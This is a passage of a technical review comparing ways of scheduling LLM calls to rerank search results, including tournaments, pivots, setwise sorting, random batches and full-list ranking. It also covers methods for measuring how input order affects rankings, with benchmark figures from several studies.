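Chen and colleagues' TourRank replaces the window with a tournament modelled on the football World Cup. The program divides the candidates into groups, and the model picks the best few from each group without ranking them. The program then sorts the winners into new groups for the next round. A field of 100 candidates shrinks to 50, 20, 10, 5 and finally 2. Each candidate earns one point for every round it survives.

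| Result | Candidates | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Out in round 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Out in round 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Out in round 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Out in round 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Out in round 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Final two | 2 | 5 |

One tournament leaves many candidates tied, including 50 with zero points. TourRank therefore runs several tournaments and adds up the points. With ten tournaments, totals range from 0 to 50, and a candidate that loses unfairly in one can still score well in the other nine.

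TourRank uses the initial order only to form groups. It spreads the highest-ranked candidates across the groups, then shuffles each group before the model sees it. Every candidate must get through three rounds to reach the last ten, wherever it started. With a sliding window, a passage at the bottom must be carried over eight times to get that far, while one at the top needs no carry-overs. When Chen and colleagues shuffled or reversed BM25's order, TourRank's scores hardly changed, while RankGPT's dropped sharply.

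The groups in a round can run at the same time, and so can separate tournaments. At most five calls therefore have to run one after another, however many tournaments the program runs. One tournament sends the model 185 passages (100 + 50 + 20 + 10 + 5), close to the 180 that the sliding window sends.

Chen and colleagues, who include the first author of the RankGPT paper, ran both methods with gpt-3.5-turbo on BM25's top 100.

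| Method | nDCG@10, 2019 | nDCG@20, 2019 | nDCG@10, 2020 | nDCG@20, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankGPT, one pass | 68.19 | 62.21 | 63.60 | 59.12 |
| TourRank, 1 tournament | 66.23 | 62.49 | 63.74 | 60.59 |
| TourRank, 2 tournaments | 69.54 | 65.03 | 65.20 | 62.78 |
| TourRank, 10 tournaments | 71.63 | 68.37 | 69.56 | 66.13 |

One tournament did no better than one pass of the window in the top ten when the model read about the same number of passages. It did slightly better over the top 20, which is consistent with the fact that a single pass of the window doesn't guarantee places 11 to 20. TourRank's clear gains came from repeating the tournament, and ten tournaments send the model about ten times as many passages as one pass of the window.

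*ListT5* also compares the window with a tournament, but a different kind of tournament. With GPT-3.5, each method took nine calls to find the top ten. Averaged over three runs, the window scored 68.4 and the tournament 67.4 on the 2019 queries, and 64.9 and 65.8 on the 2020 queries. Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the three other datasets, the tournament scored clearly higher on one about COVID-19 (76.4 against 72.6) and clearly lower on one about arguments (33.1 against 38.2), and there was no significant difference on a news collection. When BM25 supplies a reasonable order, switching to a tournament seems to add little accuracy unless the program also makes more calls.

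The benefit also varies widely between models. With Llama 3 8B, two tournaments beat the window by about 12 points on both TREC editions. With Vicuna 13B, they scored 5 points lower than the window on the 2019 queries and 11 points lower on the 2020 ones. With GPT-4o-mini, five tournaments scored 75.57 and 70.07 on the two editions, against 72.85 and 70.35 for a single pass of the window, which processes one-fifth as many passages.

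Small differences between papers deserve caution. Chen and colleagues' RankGPT run scored 68.19 on the 2019 queries, 2.4 points more than Sun and colleagues had reported for a model with the same name. On eight BEIR datasets, Chen and colleagues report an average of 49.46 for two tournaments and 49.37 for RankGPT. That 0.09-point lead is meaningless because the RankGPT scores probably come from Sun and colleagues' original run, as they are identical to the ones published earlier.

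### Top-down partitioning

Parry and colleagues compare the other candidates with a single passage, called the pivot. The model first ranks the top w candidates, and the passage it places in the middle (tenth when w is 20) becomes the pivot. The program then splits the remaining candidates into batches of w − 1, puts the pivot at the front of each batch and asks the model to rank them. At the end, the model reranks all the candidates it placed above the pivot, including those from the first call. Those it placed below the pivot go to the bottom of the final list.

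In the eight-candidate example, the first call sorts 3, 5, 1, 7 into 7, 5, 3, 1, and candidate 5, in second place, becomes the pivot. The second call compares the pivot with 2, 4 and 8, and the third compares it with 6. Candidates 8 and 6 beat the pivot and join 7, and a last call sorts these three. The result is 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 1, 4, 2, with the top four places right. This takes four calls instead of the window's three, but the two middle calls can run in parallel.

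The savings appear on longer lists. For 100 candidates and w = 20, the program makes one call for the top 20, up to five for the other 80 and usually one more to rank the winners, so seven at most. Only three have to run in sequence. The program also stops looking once it has collected a set number of candidates, called its budget. Parry and colleagues report about a third fewer calls than the sliding window at this depth, with no significant loss in ranking quality. A program can't get the full benefit of both parallel calls and early stopping, though, because if it sends all the middle batches at once, it makes the calls that early stopping would have saved.

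The method's weak point is its choice of pivot. If the first 20 passages are mostly irrelevant, a mediocre passage becomes the pivot, and many others rank above it. The budget can then fill up with passages from the next few batches before the program reaches better ones lower down. Parry and colleagues confirmed that a poor first window can hurt the ranking. Raising the budget in such cases improved nDCG@10 by more than two points but required extra calls.

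The pivot also comes first in every batch. If the model favours the first passage in a prompt, it is harder for every candidate to rank above the pivot.

### Setwise selection

In setwise selection, each call shows the model a small set of candidates, typically three to ten, and asks only for the best one. A standard sorting algorithm uses these answers and stops once it has found the top k.

One version uses heapsort. The program arranges the candidates in a tree and uses the model to compare each parent with its children. If a call can hold ten candidates, each parent can have up to nine children. If a child ranks first, it swaps places with the parent. Once every parent ranks above its children, the best candidate is at the top of the tree. The program removes it, repairs the tree and repeats this until it has the top k candidates.

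Chen and colleagues estimate that finding the top k of N candidates takes k × log_c N calls, where c is the number of candidates per call. For the top ten of 100 candidates with c = 10, the estimate is 10 × 2 = 20 calls. The formula doesn't include building the tree, which takes at least 11 more calls because 99 candidates each need a comparison with their parent. A version based on bubble sort needs about 111 calls.

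As in pairwise comparison, asking for one winner avoids most malformed output. But many calls have to wait for earlier ones, and in Chen and colleagues' measurements the heapsort version took nearly three times as long as RankGPT. One wrong judgment can also permanently remove a relevant candidate from the top k, as Gross (2025) notes in *Sift or Get Off the PoC*.

Chen and colleagues' results for heapsort with gpt-3.5-turbo are hard to interpret. Heapsort matched RankGPT on the 2019 queries, scoring 68.16, but scored 53.73 on the 2020 queries, where RankGPT reached 63.60. The bubble sort version also fell, by about 12 points, from 2019 to 2020, while none of the other zero-shot methods they tested lost more than five. They ran the public code with the settings recommended for that model, so the drop may reflect a real weakness, but a problem in the rerun could also explain it.

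### Random batches

All of these schedules assume that a first-stage search has cut the list to a few hundred candidates at most. Gross wanted to rank thousands of items with no initial order. His method, SiftRank, shuffles the whole set, splits it into batches of about ten and has the model rank each batch. It then reshuffles and repeats. Each candidate's score is its average position across these trials, so lower scores are better.

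After each trial, the program sorts the scores and looks for the point where they start to rise steeply. Once that point has stayed the same for five trials, or after 50 trials at most, the program keeps the candidates before it and starts again with only those. The discarded candidates keep their order and go below the others in the final list.

Candidates' average places settle faster at the top of the list than in the middle. With a ranker that makes no mistakes, the best candidate comes first in every batch. A middling candidate is compared with nine random others, each of which has an even chance of being better, so its place varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1.5. After five trials, its average still has a standard deviation of about 0.67. This suits a method meant to find a few good items, but it leaves the lower part of the final ranking rough.

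Gross tested SiftRank on a firmware update that fixed a security flaw. The update changed 2,197 functions, from which he produced 2,713 items, each a single function or a pair in which one calls the other. The query was the public description of the flaw. Using batches of five, SiftRank made 7,622 calls to gpt-5-nano, a small model, in 99 seconds for $0.82. The first round of trials reduced the set to 254 items. The item that finished fourth contained the vulnerable function.

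A sliding window with RankGPT's settings would need only 271 calls for a list of that length, but they would have to run one after another. An item at the bottom would have to be carried over 270 times to reach the last window, and even with a 99% chance each time, its chance of getting there would be about 7%. Random batches avoid this by treating every item the same from the start.

The evidence for SiftRank is still limited. Gross reports one security case and a small demonstration with internet domain names, and has not compared the method with others on a standard search benchmark. Its stopping rule checks only whether the scores have stabilised, which would also happen if the model made the same mistake in every batch.

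### Spending calls where the ranking is uncertain

The sliding window and TourRank spend the same number of calls on an easy query as on a hard one. *AcuRank* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by using TrueSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to estimate each candidate's relevance and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each listwise call counts as a game, and a candidate's rating rises when it finishes higher than expected.

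The program uses these ratings to calculate each candidate's chance of belonging in the top k. It sets a threshold t so that all the candidates' chances of exceeding t add up to k. Suppose t is 10. A passage with an estimate of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 has an 84% chance of exceeding the threshold, so its place is still in doubt. A passage with an estimate of 5 and the same standard deviation has a 0.6% chance. The program sends only the doubtful candidates back to the model, in groups of up to 20 with similar ratings, and stops when few doubtful candidates remain. The groups in each round don't overlap, so their calls can run at the same time.

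Yoon and colleagues compared AcuRank with one to three passes of the sliding window and with TourRank, using RankZephyr as the main ranker. They report that AcuRank consistently offered a better balance between accuracy and the number of calls. However, AcuRank takes its first ratings from the first-stage search scores, so it may treat a candidate with a very low score as safely outside the top k and never send it to the model. This is a risk when the first stage is poor.

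### Comparing the schedules

The counts below are for 100 candidates. The windows and the largest tournament groups hold 20 candidates, and setwise selection and random batches use ten per call. The nDCG@10 scores come from Chen and colleagues, who tested gpt-3.5-turbo on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, starting from BM25's order.

| Schedule | Calls | Longest chain of calls | Effect of a poor initial order | nDCG@10, 2019 / 2020 |
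|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, one pass | 9 | 9 | Large drop | 68.19 / 63.60 |
| TourRank, 1 tournament | At least 11 | 5 | Almost none | 66.23 / 63.74 |
| TourRank, 10 tournaments | At least 110 | 5 | Almost none | 71.63 / 69.56 |
| Top-down partitioning | Up to 7 | 3 | Weak pivot if the first 20 are poor | No significant loss against the window, according to Parry and colleagues |
| Setwise selection, heapsort | At least 31 | About 20 or more | None if every judgment is right, but errors are hard to undo | 68.16 / 53.73 |
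| Random batches | At least 50 | One per round of trials | None, because the program shuffles the set | No benchmark score from Gross |

Calls in different rows differ in cost and time. A call with 20 passages costs more than one with ten, and a full ordering takes longer to write than a single winner. The shortest chain is a best case, because providers limit how many requests a user can send per second. At the 30 requests per second that Chen and colleagues used, sending the calls for ten tournaments takes nearly four seconds by itself.

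When the first-stage search is good, top-down partitioning looks most efficient, since it needs fewer calls than the sliding window and most of them can run in parallel. Tournaments are the better-tested choice when the initial order is poor or missing. On an ordinary BM25 list, their extra accuracy comes mainly from repeated judgments, and the GPT-4o-mini results suggest that these help a stronger ranker less.

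## Putting the whole list in one call

Most current models can hold 100 passages in one prompt, so a program can send the whole list at once and get back a complete ordering. This approach, known as full-list ranking, avoids the sliding window's repeated reading, sequential calls and trapped passages. Whether the ranking is as good depends on three separate limits that are often all called "context length".

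### Fit, use and tracking

The prompt has to fit within the model's context length, the most text it can process at once. In *Compress-then-Rank*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count about 9,600 tokens in 100 passages from the TREC 2019 test. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, could process 4,096 tokens. By 2024, similar models could process 32,000 or 128,000, so 100 ordinary passages fit easily. A list of long documents may still not fit. In Robust04, one of the BEIR datasets, the average document has about 1,000 tokens, and the longest has more than 361,000. Researchers usually cut each document to a fixed length so that the list fits, but this may remove the part that answers the query.

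Even when the whole list fits in the context window, a model may overlook a relevant passage because of where it appears or how much other text surrounds it.

Finally, the model has to keep track of the candidates while it writes the ordering. After writing 90 identifiers out of 100, it must work out which ten remain and which of them is best. Mistakes can leave identifiers missing or repeated, but they can also produce a valid ordering whose lower half is close to arbitrary.

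Each limit has a different remedy. A longer context length only helps the list fit in the prompt. If the model uses long prompts poorly, shorter passages should help. If it loses track of the candidates, the developer can ask for only the top ten.

### Separating length from count

Adding candidates lengthens both the prompt and the ordering, so a test that only adds candidates can't show whether errors come from poor use of the prompt or poor tracking of the candidates. A better test would vary the number of candidates and their length independently. The table gives the total passage length in four versions of such a test.

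| | 100 tokens per candidate | 500 tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| 100 candidates | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |

If a model ranks 20 candidates less accurately when each has 500 tokens instead of 100, the cause is length, because the number of candidates hasn't changed. A prompt with 100 candidates of 100 tokens each contains the same 10,000 tokens as one with 20 candidates of 500 tokens each, so if the model ranks the 100 less accurately, the cause is the number of candidates.

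The comparison is fair only if the task stays equally hard, so all four versions should contain the same 20 core candidates, with neutral text to lengthen the candidates and clearly irrelevant passages to fill the longer lists. The score should cover only the order of the core candidates, averaged over several shuffles. Running each version once for a full ordering and once for the best candidate alone would also show whether the difficulty is in comparing many candidates or in writing them all down.

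### Finding a fact and ranking a list

The best-known evidence that models use long prompts poorly comes from question answering. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They varied that document's position and measured how often the models answered correctly. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, the gap could exceed 20 percentage points, and in the worst cases accuracy was lower than with no documents.

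That test requires the model to find one fact, but a ranker has to judge every candidate, so a model could pass the test and still rank badly. It could also fail the test and rank well, because BM25 puts most of the good passages near the start of the prompt, where a model with this weakness would still use them well.

In an early test in 2023, Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rank passages for the TREC 2019 queries using sliding windows of 20, 40, 60 and 80 passages. The nDCG@10 scores were 67.05, 65.51, 65.03 and 65.57, respectively. The score fell by about 1.5 points between 20 and 40 passages and then hardly changed. With 43 queries, a difference of that size may be chance. Wider windows also require fewer calls, so there are fewer chances to drop a good passage between calls, which could have hidden some of the harm from longer prompts.

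In *LongRanker*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to count the pairs of passages that GPT-3.5 ordered differently in neighbouring windows. The count rose from 67 per query with windows of 20 passages to 105 with windows of 40. But wider windows also share more pairs, 570 in a full pass compared with 360, so the proportion that changed order was about 19% with windows of 20 and 18% with windows of 40. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was no less consistent with the wider window.

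A newer test shows that a model can be good at finding items in a long prompt and still rank them poorly in one call. Dedov (2025), in *JointRank*, chose gpt-4.1-mini because it did well on a benchmark for finding particular items in very long prompts. He gave it 1,000 shuffled BM25 passages for each TREC 2019 query, about 91,000 tokens. Ranking them in one call took 21 seconds and scored 57.68. A sliding window of 100 passages scored 73.50 on the same shuffled lists, but took 19 calls and 62 seconds. Dedov's own method, which ranked overlapping blocks of 100 in parallel and merged the results, scored 70.88 in eight seconds.

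The model's answers averaged 554 tokens, too few to name all 1,000 candidates, so it was writing only a partial list. The difficulty of writing a long ordering therefore can't fully explain the low score. The result suggests that the model struggled to pick out the best passages from so many, although stopping early could also have left out good ones.

*More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking without a long written ordering. Three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters found the top ten by setwise selection, in which each call names only the best passage in a set. Average nDCG@10 was 0.690 with sets of three and 0.689 with sets of 20, but it dropped sharply with sets of 50 and 100. Since each call required only one identifier, the drop came from reading or comparing the passages. The labels may have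 contributed too, since a similar method that showed all the remaining candidates but numbered them scored 0.676.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of ranking all 100 passages on the 2019 queries. When the models wrote the complete ordering in one call, they averaged 0.668. When each call showed every remaining passage and asked only for the best and the worst, they averaged 0.687. Both methods start from the same 100 passages, so the gap of 1.9 points roughly estimates how much writing 100 identifiers in a row lowers the score. The true effect may be smaller, because later calls in the second method contain fewer passages. The second method took 50 calls and 27 times as many tokens, which is a lot for a gain of this size.

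In both of Li and colleagues' experiments, the amount of text changed along with the number of candidates. The results suggest that comparing many passages is harder for these models than writing a long answer, but they don't show whether the difficulty comes from the number of passages or their total length.

### One call against a sliding window

*Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of full-list ranking with the sliding window. It covers three open models and two from OpenAI, tested on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries and eight BEIR datasets. Each model ranked BM25's top 100 passages in one call, and then with a window of 20 passages that moved 10 at a time. The table shows nDCG@10 for models without ranking training.

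| Model | TREC 2019, window / full list | TREC 2020, window / full list | BEIR average, window / full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 62.55 / 45.33 | 58.48 / 47.86 | 45.16 / 40.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.18 / 53.50 | 59.49 / 52.17 | 45.17 / 43.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.34 / 57.44 | 64.89 / 54.42 | 49.37 / 40.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.36 / 68.80 | 67.30 / 63.02 | 51.16 / 48.98 |
| GPT-4o | 74.78 / 73.94 | 69.52 / 70.03 | 53.09 / 50.78 |

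The small models' scores dropped a lot. With the full list, Mistral scored lower on both TREC editions than BM25's order, which scores 50.58 and 47.96. GPT-4o lost less than a point on the 2019 queries and gained half a point on the 2020 ones, but lost more than two points on BEIR.

The full list did better in only six of the 50 comparisons. Three of the six were on Touché, a dataset about arguments, and Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing all the passages together may matter more there. A simpler possible explanation is that the full list did better only because the model moved fewer passages out of BM25's order, which beat both methods in five of the six cases.

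The single call was faster for every model. On Signal, a dataset of very short texts, it took about 42% less time with Qwen 2.5 and 65% less with GPT-4o. It also halved the cost of using OpenAI's models, mainly because they processed 100 passages instead of 180.

Most of the remaining time went into writing the ordering, so Liu and colleagues also tried stopping each answer after ten identifiers. With a sliding window, the model then writes ten identifiers in each of nine calls, while with the full list it writes only ten in total. In one comparison on Signal with this limit, the sliding window took 29.9 seconds and the full list took 3.8.

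### Training on complete lists

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B to rank 100 passages at once, using rankings from GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. They first needed complete rankings, which one pass of a sliding window can't guarantee. Asking the GPT model to rank all 100 passages in one call would have produced worse rankings to train on.

They removed the finished part of the list after each pass. The first pass ranks all 100 passages and fixes the top ten. The second ranks the remaining 90 and fixes places 11 to 20, and so on. This takes 9 + 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 45 calls per query, compared with 81 for nine passes over the whole list. Labelling 1,000 queries with GPT-4o cost about $261.

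They also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The usual loss treats every token in the correct answer equally, so the model is penalised as much for a mistake at place 90 as for one at place 1. Liu and colleagues used a weighted version:

L = −Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th token of the correct ordering, and wᵢ is its weight. A token in the identifier at place p has a weight of 1 + 1/log₂(p + 1), and the symbols between identifiers have a weight of 1.

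The weight is 2 for first place, 1.29 for tenth and 1.15 for hundredth. This is a mild adjustment that raises the top ten's share of the weight on identifiers from 10% to about 12%. Removing the weighting lowered the BEIR average by about 0.7 points both for the full-list model and for a version trained to rank windows of 20, so it doesn't explain why one format beats the other.

| Mistral 7B after training | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BEIR average |
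|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 20, GPT-4o-mini labels | 69.08 | 66.31 | 50.45 |
| Full list, GPT-4o-mini labels | 73.17 | 70.16 | 52.63 |
| Windows of 20, GPT-4o labels | 70.34 | 69.58 | 51.85 |
| Full list, GPT-4o labels | 72.55 | 71.29 | 52.40 |

After training, ranking the full list in one call was more accurate, and it took 29% less time on the 2019 queries. Training on only 1,000 queries raised Mistral's score on the 2019 set by 27 points, so its poor result without training did not reflect a fixed limit on what a model of that size could read.

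The full-list model's advantage over the window may come mostly from its training lists, which were five times as long. Liu and colleagues credit the interaction among all 100 passages, but another of their experiments makes that doubtful. They gave both GPT-4o-trained models only 20 candidates, so each needed one call and saw the same passages. The full-list model still led by 2.4 points on the 2019 queries, 2.5 on the 2020 queries and 1.4 on BEIR, all larger than its leads with 100 candidates.

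The trained model also depended heavily on BM25's order. On the 2019 queries, its score fell from 72.55 to 20.34 when Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages and to 5.34 when they reversed them. It had probably learned that good passages come early in the prompt. Liu and colleagues say shuffling the training lists might help, but they didn't try it. Until someone fixes this, the model is suitable only for reranking results that a first-stage search has already put in a reasonable order.

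### Changing how the model reads the list

Zhou and colleagues built LongRanker, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 queries with complete rankings from a DeepSeek model, and made two changes to how it processes a list.

The first concerns position. A language model normally numbers the tokens in a prompt from start to finish, so a token in the last passage might be number 15,000, far higher than the numbers the model often saw in training. LongRanker instead records which passage a token is in and where it falls within that passage. With 100 passages of up to 150 tokens, neither number gets very large.

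The other change lets the model use only the query, the first 20 passages in the list and the passage itself while processing each passage. This reduces computation, but it means that only BM25's top 20 can affect how other passages are processed, and a poor first-stage search would fill those places with poor passages.

LongRanker scored 73.63 and 72.18 on the two TREC editions and 52.53 on BEIR, slightly higher than Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. An unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same training scored 63.60 and 61.80 on TREC and took 14.9 seconds per query, compared with 9.9 for LongRanker. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.01 and 67.75 and took 25.7 seconds.

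Zhou and colleagues' tests cast doubt on their claim that LongRanker is accurate because it sees all the documents together. nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 73.63 to 67.97 when every passage could use all the earlier ones, and to 69.84 when no passage could use any other. The model could presumably still compare passages while writing the ordering, but letting them interact freely beforehand made the ranking worse. Using the first 40 passages scored only 62.83. Zhou and colleagues blame noise from irrelevant passages, but that doesn't explain why using all 100 scored higher.

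LongRanker's score rose from 66.09 with 20 candidates to 73.63 with 100, the list length it was trained on, then fell to 71.05 with 200. Extra candidates can't lower a perfect ranker's score, so the drop came from the model's own ranking mistakes.

### Compressing each passage

Another approach shortens the passages. Zhi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to turn each passage into eight vectors, lists of numbers that the ranker reads in place of words. They first trained this compressor to produce vectors from which a language model could reconstruct and continue the text, then trained it together with the ranker so that the vectors would retain what matters for ranking. The compressor doesn't need the query, so a search engine can compute and store the vectors in advance.

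Zhi and colleagues compressed 100 passages from about 9,600 tokens to 800 vectors on the TREC 2019 queries. Their ranker reached an nDCG@10 of 0.7905, compared with 0.7196 for a full-text ranker also based on Mistral. On a COVID-19 dataset, the input shrank from about 40,000 tokens to 800 vectors, and the score rose from 0.7780 to 0.8217. They still ranked the compressed passages in windows of 20, so neither result comes from ranking the full list in one call.

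They suggest that compression helps with the lost-in-the-middle problem, but they didn't measure how the score changed with a passage's position. Two of their results don't fit that explanation. Using 32 vectors per passage instead of eight lowered the 2019 score to 0.7382, although a window of 20 passages would still have held only 640 vectors. The method also improved the score by 42% on Signal, where the average text has only about 25 tokens, so the uncompressed input was already short. Differences in training are a more likely cause. The full-text ranker was also a weak baseline, scoring slightly lower than BM25 on the BEIR average.

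Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GistRank*, combined compression with a full-list call. Their model, based on Qwen3 4B, reads each passage with the query and compresses it into four "gist" tokens. A second step reads the gists of all 100 passages together and has a slot for each place in the ranking. The score of candidate j for place i is

s_ij = (r_i · e_j) / √D,

where r_i is the vector in the slot for place i, e_j is the average of the candidate's gist vectors, and D is the length of these vectors. Each place goes to the highest-scoring candidate not yet used. The model writes no text, so the ordering is always valid.

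Chen and colleagues measured the median time per query on the TREC 2019 queries, along with the amount of computation.

| Method | Time | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, full text | 43.3 s | 132 |
| One call, full text | 22.8 s | 71 |
| One call, summaries | 18.3 s | 28 |
| GistRank | 1.6 s | 159 |

GistRank was 14 times as fast as the full-text call even though it did more than twice as much computation. (About half of that was padding, empty input added to make the passages equally long.) It saves time by not writing 100 identifiers one after another. Having less to read can't be the main reason for the speed, because the model still has to read every passage in full to compress it. Using summaries also cut computation by 60% but time by only 20%.

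Its average nDCG@10 across both TREC editions and five BEIR datasets was 59.17, against 60.06 for Liu and colleagues' full-list model, a small loss for such a large gain in speed. But the gists depend on the query, so a search engine can't prepare them in advance and has to do the extra computation on every search.

### Full lists with the models of 2026

The poor results for small untrained models are out of date. The three models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 0.668 on the 2019 queries in a single full-list call, while the three small models in the 2024 comparison scored between 0.453 and 0.574. The two studies didn't prepare the passages in exactly the same way, but the difference in scores is large.

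There is less evidence for the strongest models. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna ordered 20, 50, 100 or 200 candidates in one request, with reasoning switched off. But the candidates were items to recommend, and the prompt contained the user's history instead of a search query. In passage search, researchers still use windows with the newest models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project on open search agents, used RankLLM's prompt and a sliding window to test GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.

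By 2024, GPT-4o ranked TREC passages almost as accurately with the full list in one call as with sliding windows, so a frontier model of 2026 may well rank 100 short passages as accurately in one call as in nine. This is less certain for longer documents and lists of 1,000, given GPT-4o's losses on BEIR and gpt-4.1-mini's result in Dedov's test. Developers can compare the two methods on 100 of their own queries at modest cost, using 100 full-list calls and 900 windowed ones.

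## Measuring how much the input order changes the ranking

Even when every candidate fits in one call, the prompt has to list them in some order. If shuffling the candidates changes the ranking, the new order may be the cause, but many models also give different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next. A test of order sensitivity has to separate the effect of order from this run-to-run variation.

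### A shuffle test with a noise baseline

Each run of the test shuffles the same candidates for the same query and ranks them in a single listwise call. With a sliding window, shuffling would also change which candidates share a call, making it hard to isolate the effect of input order.

1. Send the identical prompt several times. Any disagreement between these rankings is noise.
2. Shuffle the candidates before each call, and translate the identifiers in the answer back to the candidates they stood for.
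3. Compare the disagreement among the shuffled runs with the disagreement among the identical ones.
4. Repeat this for many queries and average the results.

In the invented example below, the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, E, and the model ranks whichever candidate it reads first up to two places too high.

| Run | Ranking when the input is always A B C D E | Shuffled input | Ranking of the shuffled input |
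|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| 2 | A B C D E | B C D E A | B A C D E |
| 3 | A B D C E | C D E A B | C A B D E |
| 4 | A B C D E | D E A B C | A D B C E |
| 5 | A B C D E | E A B C D | A B E C D |

Kendall's tau, averaged over all ten pairs of runs, is 0.92 with the fixed input and 0.44 with the shuffled ones. To make tau easier to interpret, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) compute (1 − average tau)/2 in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*. This gives the share of candidate pairs that two runs put in opposite orders. Here the share is 4% with the fixed input, which is due to noise, and 28% after shuffling, so the input order causes most of the disagreement.

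Noise can be much larger than this. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly scored the importance of the same predictors, and agreement between the resulting rankings averaged only 0.25 to 0.5 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. A shuffle test on such a model would show substantial disagreement even if order had no effect.

Turning off random sampling reduces the noise but may not remove it. Frohmann and colleagues found that an identical prompt did not get exactly the same score in separate batches, and they could not control sampling in the interface they used for GPT-5.4. The noise may also vary with the input order, so a more careful test runs every shuffled order twice. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a statistical model to separate the effect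 of changing the prompt from sampling noise. For nearly all models and datasets, the prompt's effect was significantly larger than the noise.

The program that calls the model can also make the ranking depend on input order, if it uses that order to place candidates the model left out or to break ties. In Frohmann and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half of the candidate pairs. In one test, the model scored several answers to a prompt, and the program took the best and worst as a training pair. When the answers were reshuffled, this pair changed 49% of the time if the tie-break ignored input order, and 85% of the time if tied answers stayed in input order.

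Two shuffles per query can be enough to estimate the average effect of input order over many queries, but they don't reliably show which queries are unstable. Du ranked lists of 20 items in eight different orders with two 7-billion-parameter models. A query's instability across two orders had a correlation of only −0.06 to 0.28 with its instability across four others. When the four included the original two, the correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because both measurements used some of the same runs. Using four orders to predict another four clearly helped in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset.

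### What each measure misses

| Measure | Same input | Shuffled input |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between two runs | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Pairs that change order at least once | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Candidates that two runs' top twos share, on average | 2 | 1.3 |
| Cycles among majority preferences | None | None |

Recording how often each pair of items changes order is more informative than average tau or a count of the pairs that ever flip. Average tau doesn't show whether a few pairs flip constantly or many flip occasionally. The count shows how widespread flipping is, but it grows with the number of runs, since one odd ranking in a hundred is enough to add a pair.

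Agreement on the top k matters most when only those candidates will be used. It doesn't account for their order or for anything ranked below them, and the amount expected by chance depends on the length of the list. Two random top twos from five candidates would share 0.8 candidates on average, so an average of 1.3 is only 0.5 above chance.

A cycle occurs when most runs put A above B, most put B above C, and most put C above A. No single ranking can contain a cycle, so cycles appear only when runs are combined. Rankings can be unstable even when there is no cycle. In the example, seven pairs flip, but each flips in only one run of five, so the majority preferences still give A, B, C, D, E.

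These measures don't show which input places the model favours, but averaging the final ranks of the candidates that stood in each place does. In the example, every candidate appears once in every place, so an unbiased model would average 3 for each place. The actual averages, from first place to last, are 1.6, 3.0, 3.0, 3.6 and 3.8, so the model favours the candidate it reads first.

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled 20 passages retrieved with BM25, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank them in one call, and counted, for each pair of positions, how often the earlier passage finished below the later one. A ranker unaffected by position would reverse every pair half the time. Relative to its own average, GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than pairs at the ends, while GPT-4 reversed more pairs near the end than near the start. A correction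 designed for one of these models might therefore not suit the other.

Rankings that score about equally well can also lead to different decisions. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of a model that reads passages together and scores each one. The versions' nDCG@10 scores were within 0.010 of one another. But when a program kept every passage above a fixed score, the passages kept after two shuffles overlapped by 66% with one version and 84% with another. The problem was worse when an off-the-shelf model answered a prompt. Across ten shuffles, its first choice was right in some orders and wrong in others for 65.4% of queries.

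### Even exposure with unstable rankings

A model can treat all places equally on average and still give a different ranking every time.

| Input | Ranking | Input place of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | A B C D E | 1 |
| B C D E A | C D E A B | 2 |
| C D E A B | E A B C D | 3 |
| D E A B C | B C D E A | 4 |
| E A B C D | D E A B C | 5 |

Across the five runs, each input place produces one winner and has an average final rank of exactly 3, so a check based on these figures would not detect position bias. The favoured place changes from run to run, so the advantages cancel out in the average but still affect each ranking. Every candidate wins once, and the average tau between runs is 0. The preferences also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, C beating D, D beating E, and E beating A, each in four of the five runs.

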